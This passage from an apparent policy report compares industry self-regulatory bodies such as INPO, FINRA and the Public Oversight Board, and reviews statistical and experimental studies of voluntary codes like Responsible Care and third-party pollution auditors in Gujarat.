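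A bad grade also cost operators money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures operators against damage to their own plants, charged lower premiums to plants with top grades. It also required operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No operator had ever left INPO, and the commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss removing cover from any that did. Leaving was therefore far riskier for a nuclear operator than leaving the press's self-regulatory body was for a British newspaper publisher.

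The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close, whereas INPO's heaviest formal sanction is to suspend a member. INPO describes how the two work together in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator hasn't reported it, INPO undertakes to make sure the NRC finds out.

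INPO is badly designed by the standards that Leveson set for the press. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member utilities, and the outsiders on its advisory council can only give advice. Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body with this funding can be impartial. However, INPO does not lobby for nuclear power. The oil spill commission thought this essential, and said the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying made it unfit to police oil companies.

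INPO's ties to the industry give it expertise. It can pay industry salaries, and an inspector who helps run a similar plant is hard to fool. Visiting inspectors also have a reason to be strict, because an accident at the plant could damage their own employers. An editor who judged a rival newspaper at the Press Complaints Commission risked much less by being lenient.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

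INPO's reputation for toughness owes much to Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania that the NRC closed in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. But INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a less flattering account in a confidential letter to a director of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

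In December 1984, INPO told the company's top executives that performance at the Peach Bottom plant was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and late in 1986 it improved the grade to a 4. The plant kept running throughout. In 2011, a grade of 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown.

The NRC finally acted on a tip, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. According to Pate's letter, the tip came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to the utility, without success. Internal investigators then heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the previous months. INPO had recognised the bad management early, but more than two years of private pressure had not fixed it.

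INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. A panel of industry executives criticised the company's recovery plan, and INPO objected that the company was blaming its operators while nobody at headquarters had faced consequences. In October 1987 the chief executive asked INPO's inspectors, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded it on 29 January. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

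Executives elsewhere concluded that INPO could help to end careers. Rees found that peer pressure worked, but at Peach Bottom it worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and INPO had taken its criticism beyond the people it was criticising. The closure also cost far more than any fine. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's costs at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history.

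### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

Early in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the reactor's steel lid. Boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten through steel that was normally 165 mm thick. Only 6.35 mm of stainless-steel lining remained, according to Nuclear Engineering International. GAO (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

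NRC inspectors found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998. INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams probably visited at least once while the steel was corroding. One of INPO's main jobs was to spread lessons from one plant to others, but *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, which summarises the official inquiry, says that the NRC, the owner and the industry all failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants.

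The NRC's legal powers did not help because the agency chose not to use them in time. Its staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, but the owner, FirstEnergy, insisted that the plant could run safely until a planned closure at the end of March. The agency shelved the order and accepted a closure on 16 February instead, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS. INPO responded to the discovery by starting special visits in 2003 to look for this kind of leak.

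Davis-Besse weakens the case that INPO made American nuclear plants safer, but doesn't refute it. The plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and their workers receive less radiation. INPO probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and operators had a commercial reason to improve. INPO puts the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare its members with American non-members.

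INPO's record is harder to judge because it does not publish its grades. People living near Davis-Besse could not find out how it had rated the plant, and outsiders cannot count how often it has given a good grade shortly before a serious failure. A campaign group sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

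INPO argues that staff speak frankly only because they trust it to keep their words private. This is a good reason to protect interviews and detailed reports, but a weaker one for hiding a plant's grade, which the insurer and every rival chief executive already know. If grades were published, inspectors might hesitate to give a 4 for fear of causing a local panic. But the secrecy also protected Philadelphia Electric's executives from public scrutiny for more than two years.

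INPO's coverage may also soon shrink. Every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it, but many start-ups now hope to build reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. INPO replied that it was already in contact with most of the leading newcomers.

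At the same time, the NRC was planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO gets part of its strength from the NRC, so it might have less influence over a stubborn member if the agency were weaker. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that any oil-industry version of INPO would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

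### The stockbrokers who avoided odd eighths

Stockbrokers' self-regulation has a firmer basis in law. A 1938 act let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government should keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to the Cato Institute. From 1971 the NASD also owned Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, so it was regulating a business it wanted to expand.

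On Nasdaq, dealers called market makers quote one price at which they will buy a share and a higher price at which they will sell it. An investor who buys and then sells loses the gap between the best prices on offer. In the early 1990s, market makers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they used only even eighths, such as $20¼ or $20½. This kept the gap at 25 cents or more, when it could have been as small as 12.5 cents. On 1,000 shares, a 25-cent gap costs the investor $250 instead of $125. In an antitrust complaint described in the Federal Register, the Justice Department called the practice an agreement to fix prices.

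In August 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had known by 1990 of signs that dealers were avoiding narrowing the gap between their buying and selling prices. At a meeting in June 1990, a member of its trading committee described the practice as an "ethic", and others said that dealers who narrowed the gap were telephoned and asked why. The committee left the matter to a trade association. Two years later the NASD's top management received a senior executive's memo about the absence of odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers who offered better prices, but again nobody investigated.

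The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz made the practice public in 1994, with a study suggesting that market makers were tacitly colluding. The NASD issued denials and sponsored research to discredit the idea. It sometimes took precautions against unwelcome results, and one contract with an outside economist let it block publication for $1,000. By not investigating, the NASD also avoided finding misconduct that it would have had to disclose or hide.

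Market makers dominated the committees that ran Nasdaq and much of the disciplinary process. Committees of brokers could veto cases that the NASD's staff wanted to bring. Market makers disliked an automatic system for small orders, and the staff prioritized pursuing firms that traded heavily through it. The staff even listed a telephone number for complaints about the system. The SEC found that the NASD's enforcement was unbalanced, though it did not say that the cases against those firms lacked merit.

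Shared interests had opposite effects in the two industries because a nuclear operator loses when a rival is careless, while a market maker gained when its rivals kept a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. When misconduct benefits the whole industry, members have no reason to want a strict regulator unless they fear that outsiders will discover it.

### How the SEC rebuilt the NASD

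The SEC had powers that no British authority had over the press bodies. Its staff subpoenaed recordings of traders' telephone calls and reviewed thousands of hours of them. The SEC could also punish the NASD itself. Before 1975, it could do little about a negligent self-regulatory body except cancel its registration or write new rules, and it rarely acted. In 1975 Congress gave it intermediate penalties, which it used against four other bodies or groups of bodies before the NASD case. These penalties resemble the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but they apply to the self-regulatory body instead of the firm.

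The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. Some of its reforms came from a committee it had appointed in 1994, led by former senator Warren Rudman. The committee could not examine the matters that the SEC was investigating, and British publishers later put a similar restriction on Baroness Buscombe's review. Unlike her review, the committee recommended a real change in who held power. The NASD moved regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, with people from outside the industry holding half the seats on each subsidiary's board and a majority on the parent's.

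Under the settlement, brokers also lost their veto over disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers began chairing the panels. Brokers still held the majority on each panel because the SEC wanted to keep their knowledge of the market. The NASD committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. Investors obtained much more by suing brokerages, 37 of which settled in 1998 for about $1.03 billion.

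The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It had supervised the NASD throughout the scandal, yet it opened a formal inquiry only after the economists' study, several lawsuits and critical press reports. Supervised self-regulation did not prevent the misconduct, but it allowed an agency with legal powers to investigate afterwards and force the NASD to change without its members' consent.

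### FINRA's design and record

In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its members, and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium-sized and large firms. FINRA funds most of its work through fees based mainly on members' revenue, staff and trading.

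The industry still funds FINRA, but a firm cannot easily threaten to withdraw its money. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) explains that federal law has generally required brokers to join a self-regulatory body since 1983. FINRA now has more than 3,200 member firms. It can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm can hardly stay in business.

The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and the courts have recently strengthened this check. In 2024, in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. The Cato Institute warns that more supervision brings the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, but the NASD's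 conduct in the 1990s is a good reason to accept them.

FINRA's critics got new attention in July 2026, when the head of Google DeepMind proposed FINRA as a model for AI. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that it serves the brokers who fund it more than it serves investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, says its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay millions occasionally than to comply. FINRA's largest fine by 2021 was the $57 million it imposed that year on the trading app Robinhood. That was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, well above the 1% limit Leveson proposed for newspapers. But few of FINRA's fines are close to that size.

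FINRA has responded partly by changing its guidelines. In 2022 it removed the upper limit on recommended fines for many serious violations by medium-sized and large firms. Some brokers instead suspect that FINRA fines them to raise money, so it publishes a yearly account of how it spends the fines.

Another dispute concerns a rule that allows FINRA to label firms with unusually bad records as "restricted". FINRA can require such a firm to set aside money so that customers who win claims are more likely to be paid. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investment disputes, found that FINRA labelled no firms in the rule's first year, although at least 13 deserved it according to SLCG's analysis of public records.

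FINRA's defence is that the rule lets a firm that meets the initial criteria avoid the label by cutting staff, so an empty list could mean that the threat of the label led firms to dismiss their riskiest brokers. It could also mean that FINRA was reluctant to use the rule. FINRA could settle the question by publishing how many firms it considered and what they did to avoid the label.

FINRA also survived a larger scandal than the one that forced the NASD to reorganise. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in December 2008, had once chaired Nasdaq, and his firm had belonged to the NASD for decades. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board concluded that examiners had missed opportunities to question his business. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings about Madoff. FINRA kept its members and its powers, but this is weak evidence of its credibility because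 the members had no other body to join.

### The auditors who reviewed one another

Companies pay the auditors who check their published accounts. In 1977, after several corporate failures had led Congress to consider a law, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a system of peer review. Firms that audited listed companies had another firm examine their quality controls and a sample of their audits every three years. A five-member Public Oversight Board, with no practising auditors, monitored the reviews.

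The board was more independent of its industry than INPO or the old NASD, but it depended on dues from the audit firms and had no power to punish them. It relied on persuasion and on publishing its opinions. None of the largest firms ever failed a peer review.

In 2000 the firms used their control of the Public Oversight Board's funding. That January, an investigation reported more than 8,000 breaches at PricewaterhouseCoopers of rules that included a ban on owning shares in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the board to arrange checks of the other large firms, but in May the institute's section for those firms told the board that it would not pay for them. The firms were already fighting an SEC plan to limit the consulting they could sell to audit clients, so they had little wish to fund checks that might support the SEC's case.

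A new charter in 2001 promised the board a more secure budget. The change was sensible but late, and it gave the board no power to discipline anyone. The dispute also shows that a self-regulatory body can have enough money for its routine work while its funders refuse to pay for the investigation that matters most, a problem that a review of its annual accounts would miss.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, passed its last peer review, which Deloitte & Touche carried out. The result became public at the start of January 2002, a month after Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, filed for bankruptcy. Peer reviewers did not examine audits that were the subject of lawsuits, which excluded Andersen's audit of Enron. The reviewers had another reason for concern, since the SEC had fined Andersen $7 million in June 2001 over its audits of Waste Management.

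Days after the review appeared, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. In June a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and that summer the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Under peer review, Deloitte had little to gain by criticising Andersen, and another large firm would later review Deloitte. INPO's visiting inspectors have the same reason to be lenient, but they also know that an accident at one nuclear plant would threaten the whole industry. When Andersen collapsed, its rivals suffered from the loss of public confidence and the law that followed, but they also took over its clients.

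In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new oversight body. He had discussed the plan with the large firms but not with the Public Oversight Board, which voted to close in protest.

### The statutory board that replaced it

Congress went further than Pitt had planned. In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. The board is legally a private corporation, but it is not a self-regulatory body. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it, rather than audit firms. A firm must register with the board to audit a listed company.

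Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board visit the largest audit firms every year. In their 2023 inspections, they found serious shortcomings in about 46% of the audits they examined. That figure exaggerates how common such problems are because inspectors choose riskier audits, but the public never got a comparable figure under the earlier system of peer review. The law still keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects them within a year.

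The board's statutory status did not stop KPMG from trying to outwit it. The firm hired some of the board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, and several of the people involved faced criminal charges. A self-regulatory body that depended on KPMG's dues would have had more trouble surviving such a case, but a public body can also struggle to keep its distance from the industry.

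The PCAOB has since become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work into the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The board entered 2026 with a budget about 9% smaller than the year before. Audit firms can no longer cut off the board's funding, but whoever controls the SEC can change the board's direction. The SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members in January 2026, and it had also dismissed a chairman in 2021, when the other party was in power.

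### What separates the survivors from the failure

| | INPO | NASD and FINRA | Public Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Members' chief executives hold nearly all board seats | Outside majority since 1996 | No practising auditors on the board |
| Funding | Members' dues | Members' fees | Audit firms' dues |
| Sanctions | Grades shown to rivals, suspension | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Published criticism |
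| Coverage | Every licensed operator | Most brokers, by law | Firms that audited listed companies |
| Statutory backstop | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC can punish and reorganise the body | The SEC could punish auditors but not the board |

The number of independent members does not explain which bodies survived. The board that failed had the most, while INPO, which has lasted longest without a forced reorganisation, has almost none. Neither does funding, since each industry paid for its own body.

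Members have more to lose by resisting INPO and FINRA, which survived, than they did by resisting the Public Oversight Board, which failed. An operator that leaves INPO puts its insurance at risk, and a broker that leaves FINRA must give up most of its business. The audit firms refused to pay for an investigation in 2000 and suffered no comparable penalty. INPO can also follow up its findings through the insurer and the NRC, and FINRA can impose penalties itself, while the Public Oversight Board could do little more than publish its view.

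All three bodies were poor at exposing the misconduct that mattered most. Contract engineers reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and two economists pointed out the missing odd-eighth quotes. Reporters and sceptical investors raised doubts about Enron before Andersen's peer reviewers gave the firm a clean report. A federal regulator was present each time, but this did not make up for the industry body's failure to look. Federal regulators made more difference afterwards, when the NRC closed Peach Bottom and the SEC rebuilt the NASD.

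INPO and FINRA also survived for different reasons, so a new body could not simply copy whichever features it liked. INPO relies on its members' fear of a disaster that would hurt them all, and that fear would not have restrained market makers who profited together. FINRA relies on compulsory membership, which lets a body survive whether or not the public trusts it. INPO's survival is more impressive because its members could legally leave, but no American reactor has melted down since 1979, so it is unknown whether they would stay after another meltdown.

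## Statistical studies of firms under voluntary codes

Unlike the nuclear industry, the American chemical industry has many firms outside its self-regulatory scheme, so researchers can compare members with non-members. In 1990, the main trade association required its 130 member firms to follow its code, Responsible Care. More than a thousand other chemical firms did not belong to the association. Plants in both groups had to report their toxic emissions to the government.

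In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The disaster prompted the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, to adopt the Responsible Care code in October 1989 and make it a condition of membership. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

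The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results firms had to achieve. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could satisfy this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

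According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only an outside consultant knew at first how individual members were doing. In 1996 the association's board set an end-of-1999 deadline for putting the code into practice and began giving a committee the names of firms that were behind. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association says it never expelled anyone.

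### Pollution at members' plants

Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals have had to report their emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used it to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below the level they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

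Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began. They were also larger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies they recognised. Members' scores then improved by 0.045 less each year than those of comparable firms, which is about a ninth of the typical variation in a firm's yearly improvement. The difference is small for one year but adds up if it continues.

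A second calculation, using total emissions, gave a similar result. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction even if the code had contributed nothing to it.

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary code, which makes its effect hard to isolate. If a code attracts firms that find pollution hard to cut, as the theory of adverse selection predicts, its members may improve slowly whether or not the code works. King and Lenox first adjusted for firms' size, starting emissions and other measured differences. They then ran a stricter test that controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over time, including those they could not measure. This test relied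 on firms that joined or left during the period, and it showed no statistically significant effect.

Few firms joined or left the code, so the stricter test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the code slowed its members' progress, but more confident that it had not sped it up. They also warned that members might look dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

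Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised the data in King and Lenox's earlier study as well as its treatment of selection. King and Lenox had estimated plants' size in earlier years partly from the change in output that each plant reported. Plants report this change so inconsistently that one whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead obtained yearly employee numbers for each plant.

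To deal with selection, the researchers looked for an "instrument", meaning something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. One instrument was based on conditions at the firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to come under the code. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. If plants that come under the code for this sort of reason also become cleaner, the code is probably the reason.

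An early draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. A simple comparison linked membership with about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee. When they corrected for selection, the figure fell to between 3% and 5%, and they could not rule out zero. Most of the gap therefore seemed to come from the kind of firm that joined.

The 2013 version of the study covered 3,278 plants and gave a much worse result for the code. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of progress.

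An estimate that changes so much between versions must depend heavily on the choice of sample and method. Some of the instruments are also questionable. One was whether a firm belonged to the trade association before the code existed, but firms may have joined because they expected trouble over pollution, which would link early membership to pollution for reasons unrelated to the code. The 15.9% figure is therefore less secure than the more modest finding common to all these studies, that the code did not reduce members' pollution on average.

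Averages can hide large differences between firms. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized member companies in 1995. Some companies said the code had little effect on what they did, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking" and had spent heavily on it. All 16 had begun checking the safety practices of the companies that transported their chemicals, a change that would not appear in the emissions data.

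### Accidents may have fallen

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, counting only those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

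In the raw figures, by contrast, members' plants had more accidents than non-members'. The table gives the rates from *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members', as recorded | 1.12 |
| Members', as recorded | 1.59 |
| Members', as the model estimates them | 1.32 |
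| Members', if their owners had not joined | 4.31 |

The 69.3% reduction is the difference between the last two rows. It implies that without the code, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members'. Members tended to have larger plants in dirtier branches of the industry, but that is a large gap to attribute to such differences. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10% level.

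Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method, matching members' plants with similar-looking plants owned by non-members. This gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30%. They estimated that even this reduction saved $180 million a year. But they found no significant effect on fatal accidents, which were too few to give a precise estimate.

*Celebrating 30 Years of Responsible Care*, published by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, describes member companies as almost three times safer than the chemical industry overall. This is a raw comparison, like the recorded rates in the table that favour non-members, so neither measures the code's effect.

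The same code could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs the firm money in damages and insurance, and workers want to avoid one. Managers can often make a plant safer by paying more attention to it, and the code required chief executives to sign a yearly report and face questions from their peers. Cutting emissions usually requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict many of the chemicals in the database. So the code may have worked as a reminder to firms that already had good reasons to improve, but not when improvement would have cost them money.

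### Calmer investors

Barnett and King's study, described earlier with the economic models, used a third measure, share prices. They tracked 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident at another firm, and compared their share prices with those expected from movements in the wider market.

Accidents almost stopped hurting other firms' share prices under the Responsible Care code because investors reacted differently to accidents at member firms. Before the code, an accident at a firm in the trade association lowered other firms' value by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a firm outside it. This difference disappeared under the code.

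King and Lenox explain why a trade association might settle for protecting its industry's reputation without improving its conduct. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on, which publicity can't replace. Pollution hurts chemical firms mainly through what other people think of them, so their association can help them by changing those opinions without reducing pollution.

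The share-price study does not prove that this happened, because Barnett and King tested how investors reacted to accidents, not to news about emissions. The evidence that members failed to improve is strongest for emissions, whereas the code may have reduced accidents. If members' plants became safer, investors were right to worry less about them.

### Outside certification

King is optimistic about the industry's later reforms, including outside checks, partly because of research he cites in the Tuck School of Business article. In that research, members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. But certification became compulsory only in 2005, so the research was too early to test the requirement.

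In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested whether emissions changed differently at members' and non-members' plants after the 2005 rule made certification compulsory. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Comparing changes in emissions accounts for members being dirtier at the start and for anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession. They found no discernible effect on emissions.

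*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) applies a similar method to 1,136 plants over the same years and also finds no significant effect. Certification may still have helped modestly, since serious accidents are so uncommon that a study could easily miss a small improvement. But certification was supposed to correct the programme's main weakness, and if it had greatly changed members' conduct, at least one of the two studies would probably have detected it.

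The content of the checks may explain the disappointing results. Nash describes the voluntary checks that members could request from 1994. A team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, checked that a company had, for example, a written plan for chemical spills during transport. The team did not assess whether the plan worked, and the company decided who could read the report. The later certificates also covered management systems rather than pollution levels. Auditors may also be lenient towards firms that pay them, a possibility that other researchers have tested in a randomised trial.

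### Expulsion and the firms a code attracts

Checks also achieve little if nothing happens to a firm that fails them. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared the membership of environmental codes run by four American trade associations. They found that heavier polluters tended to join codes that lacked a credible threat of expulsion, and that such a threat seemed to keep them away. This fits the theory of adverse selection, though a comparison of only four programmes can't rule out other differences between the industries as the cause.

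Chemical distributors had one of the stricter codes. Their association expelled three firms in 1995 for refusing an outside check of their policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing site inspections. It would not name any of the firms, so the public could not avoid them.

The distributors' association could be strict because its members did business with chemical manufacturers, which Responsible Care required to check the distributors they used. Many distributors were tired of a separate audit from every supplier, and the association's code replaced these with a single outside inspection. A distributor that left the association would still have had to satisfy its suppliers. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners. The idea is promising, but when Nash wrote, researchers had not yet tested whether the distributors'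 code improved conduct.

### Promises and government inspectors

Government inspections may also affect whether firms keep their promises. The US Environmental Protection Agency can reduce penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American plants that had committed to police themselves in this way were more likely to follow through if regulators closely inspected them and their competitors.

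Plants with poor records were less likely to keep the promise, as were those that had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel think such threats can weaken a manager's own wish to comply. The finding complicates the case for a statutory backstop, because firms that commit under threat may be less likely to follow through. However, regulators may have threatened the plants least willing to change, which might have broken their promises anyway.

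Toffel and Short found that plants that had committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals on average. Regulators also began to scrutinize these plants less. This is sensible if the plants have improved, since inspectors can spend their time elsewhere, but risky if the plants keep their commitment only because they are inspected.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care also had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are a good measure of regulators' trust because they are not a response to something a plant has just done. The favour was limited, since members' overall chance of an inspection did not fall. Still, regulators seem to have rewarded firms for joining a programme that, on the available evidence, had not made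 them cleaner.

### Disasters are too rare to count

Responsible Care began because of the Bhopal disaster, but none of these studies can show whether it made another such disaster less likely. The emissions data mostly cover pollution from plants' ordinary operation. Barnett and King excluded Bhopal from their analysis because it was so extreme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents over 14 years, none of them remotely comparable to Bhopal.

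A longer list of plants would not solve the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose that members' plants together have a one in 50 chance of a disaster each year, and that a good code would cut it to one in 100. The chance of 14 years with no disaster is then about 75% without the code and 87% with it. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it is very weak evidence of whether the code works. Researchers would need centuries of data to tell the two apart, and the industry would be very different by then.

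Researchers can instead count smaller accidents, but these can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster because the causes can differ. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had taken the site's low personal injury rate as a sign that it was safe. A company can prevent falls and burns by changing how people work while neglecting corroded pipes and faulty alarms that could lead to a disaster.

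Finger and Gamper-Rabindran partly addressed this by separately counting accidents that involved leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or violations of safety rules related to the code, and estimated that membership reduced them by 85.9%. Such accidents are probably a better guide to the risk of disaster than all accidents, but the estimate depends on the same assumptions as the 69.3% figure and is no more certain.

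## Experiments on paid inspectors and penalties, and surveys of public trust

Many firms choose and pay their own inspectors, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test whether this makes inspectors lenient (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They chose at random which factories came under new rules. This avoided the main weakness of the chemical industry studies, in which firms chose whether to join.

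### Auditors who reported clean factories

Since 1996 a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired an audit firm, which had to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

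The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They had raised the money themselves, so the plants could not threaten to withhold it. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

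The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept soot and dust from their boilers within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with a fifth of the colleges'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because it passes and a much lower one might look suspicious.

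Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 in 100 readings as compliant. The new rules cut this to roughly 5 in 100. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

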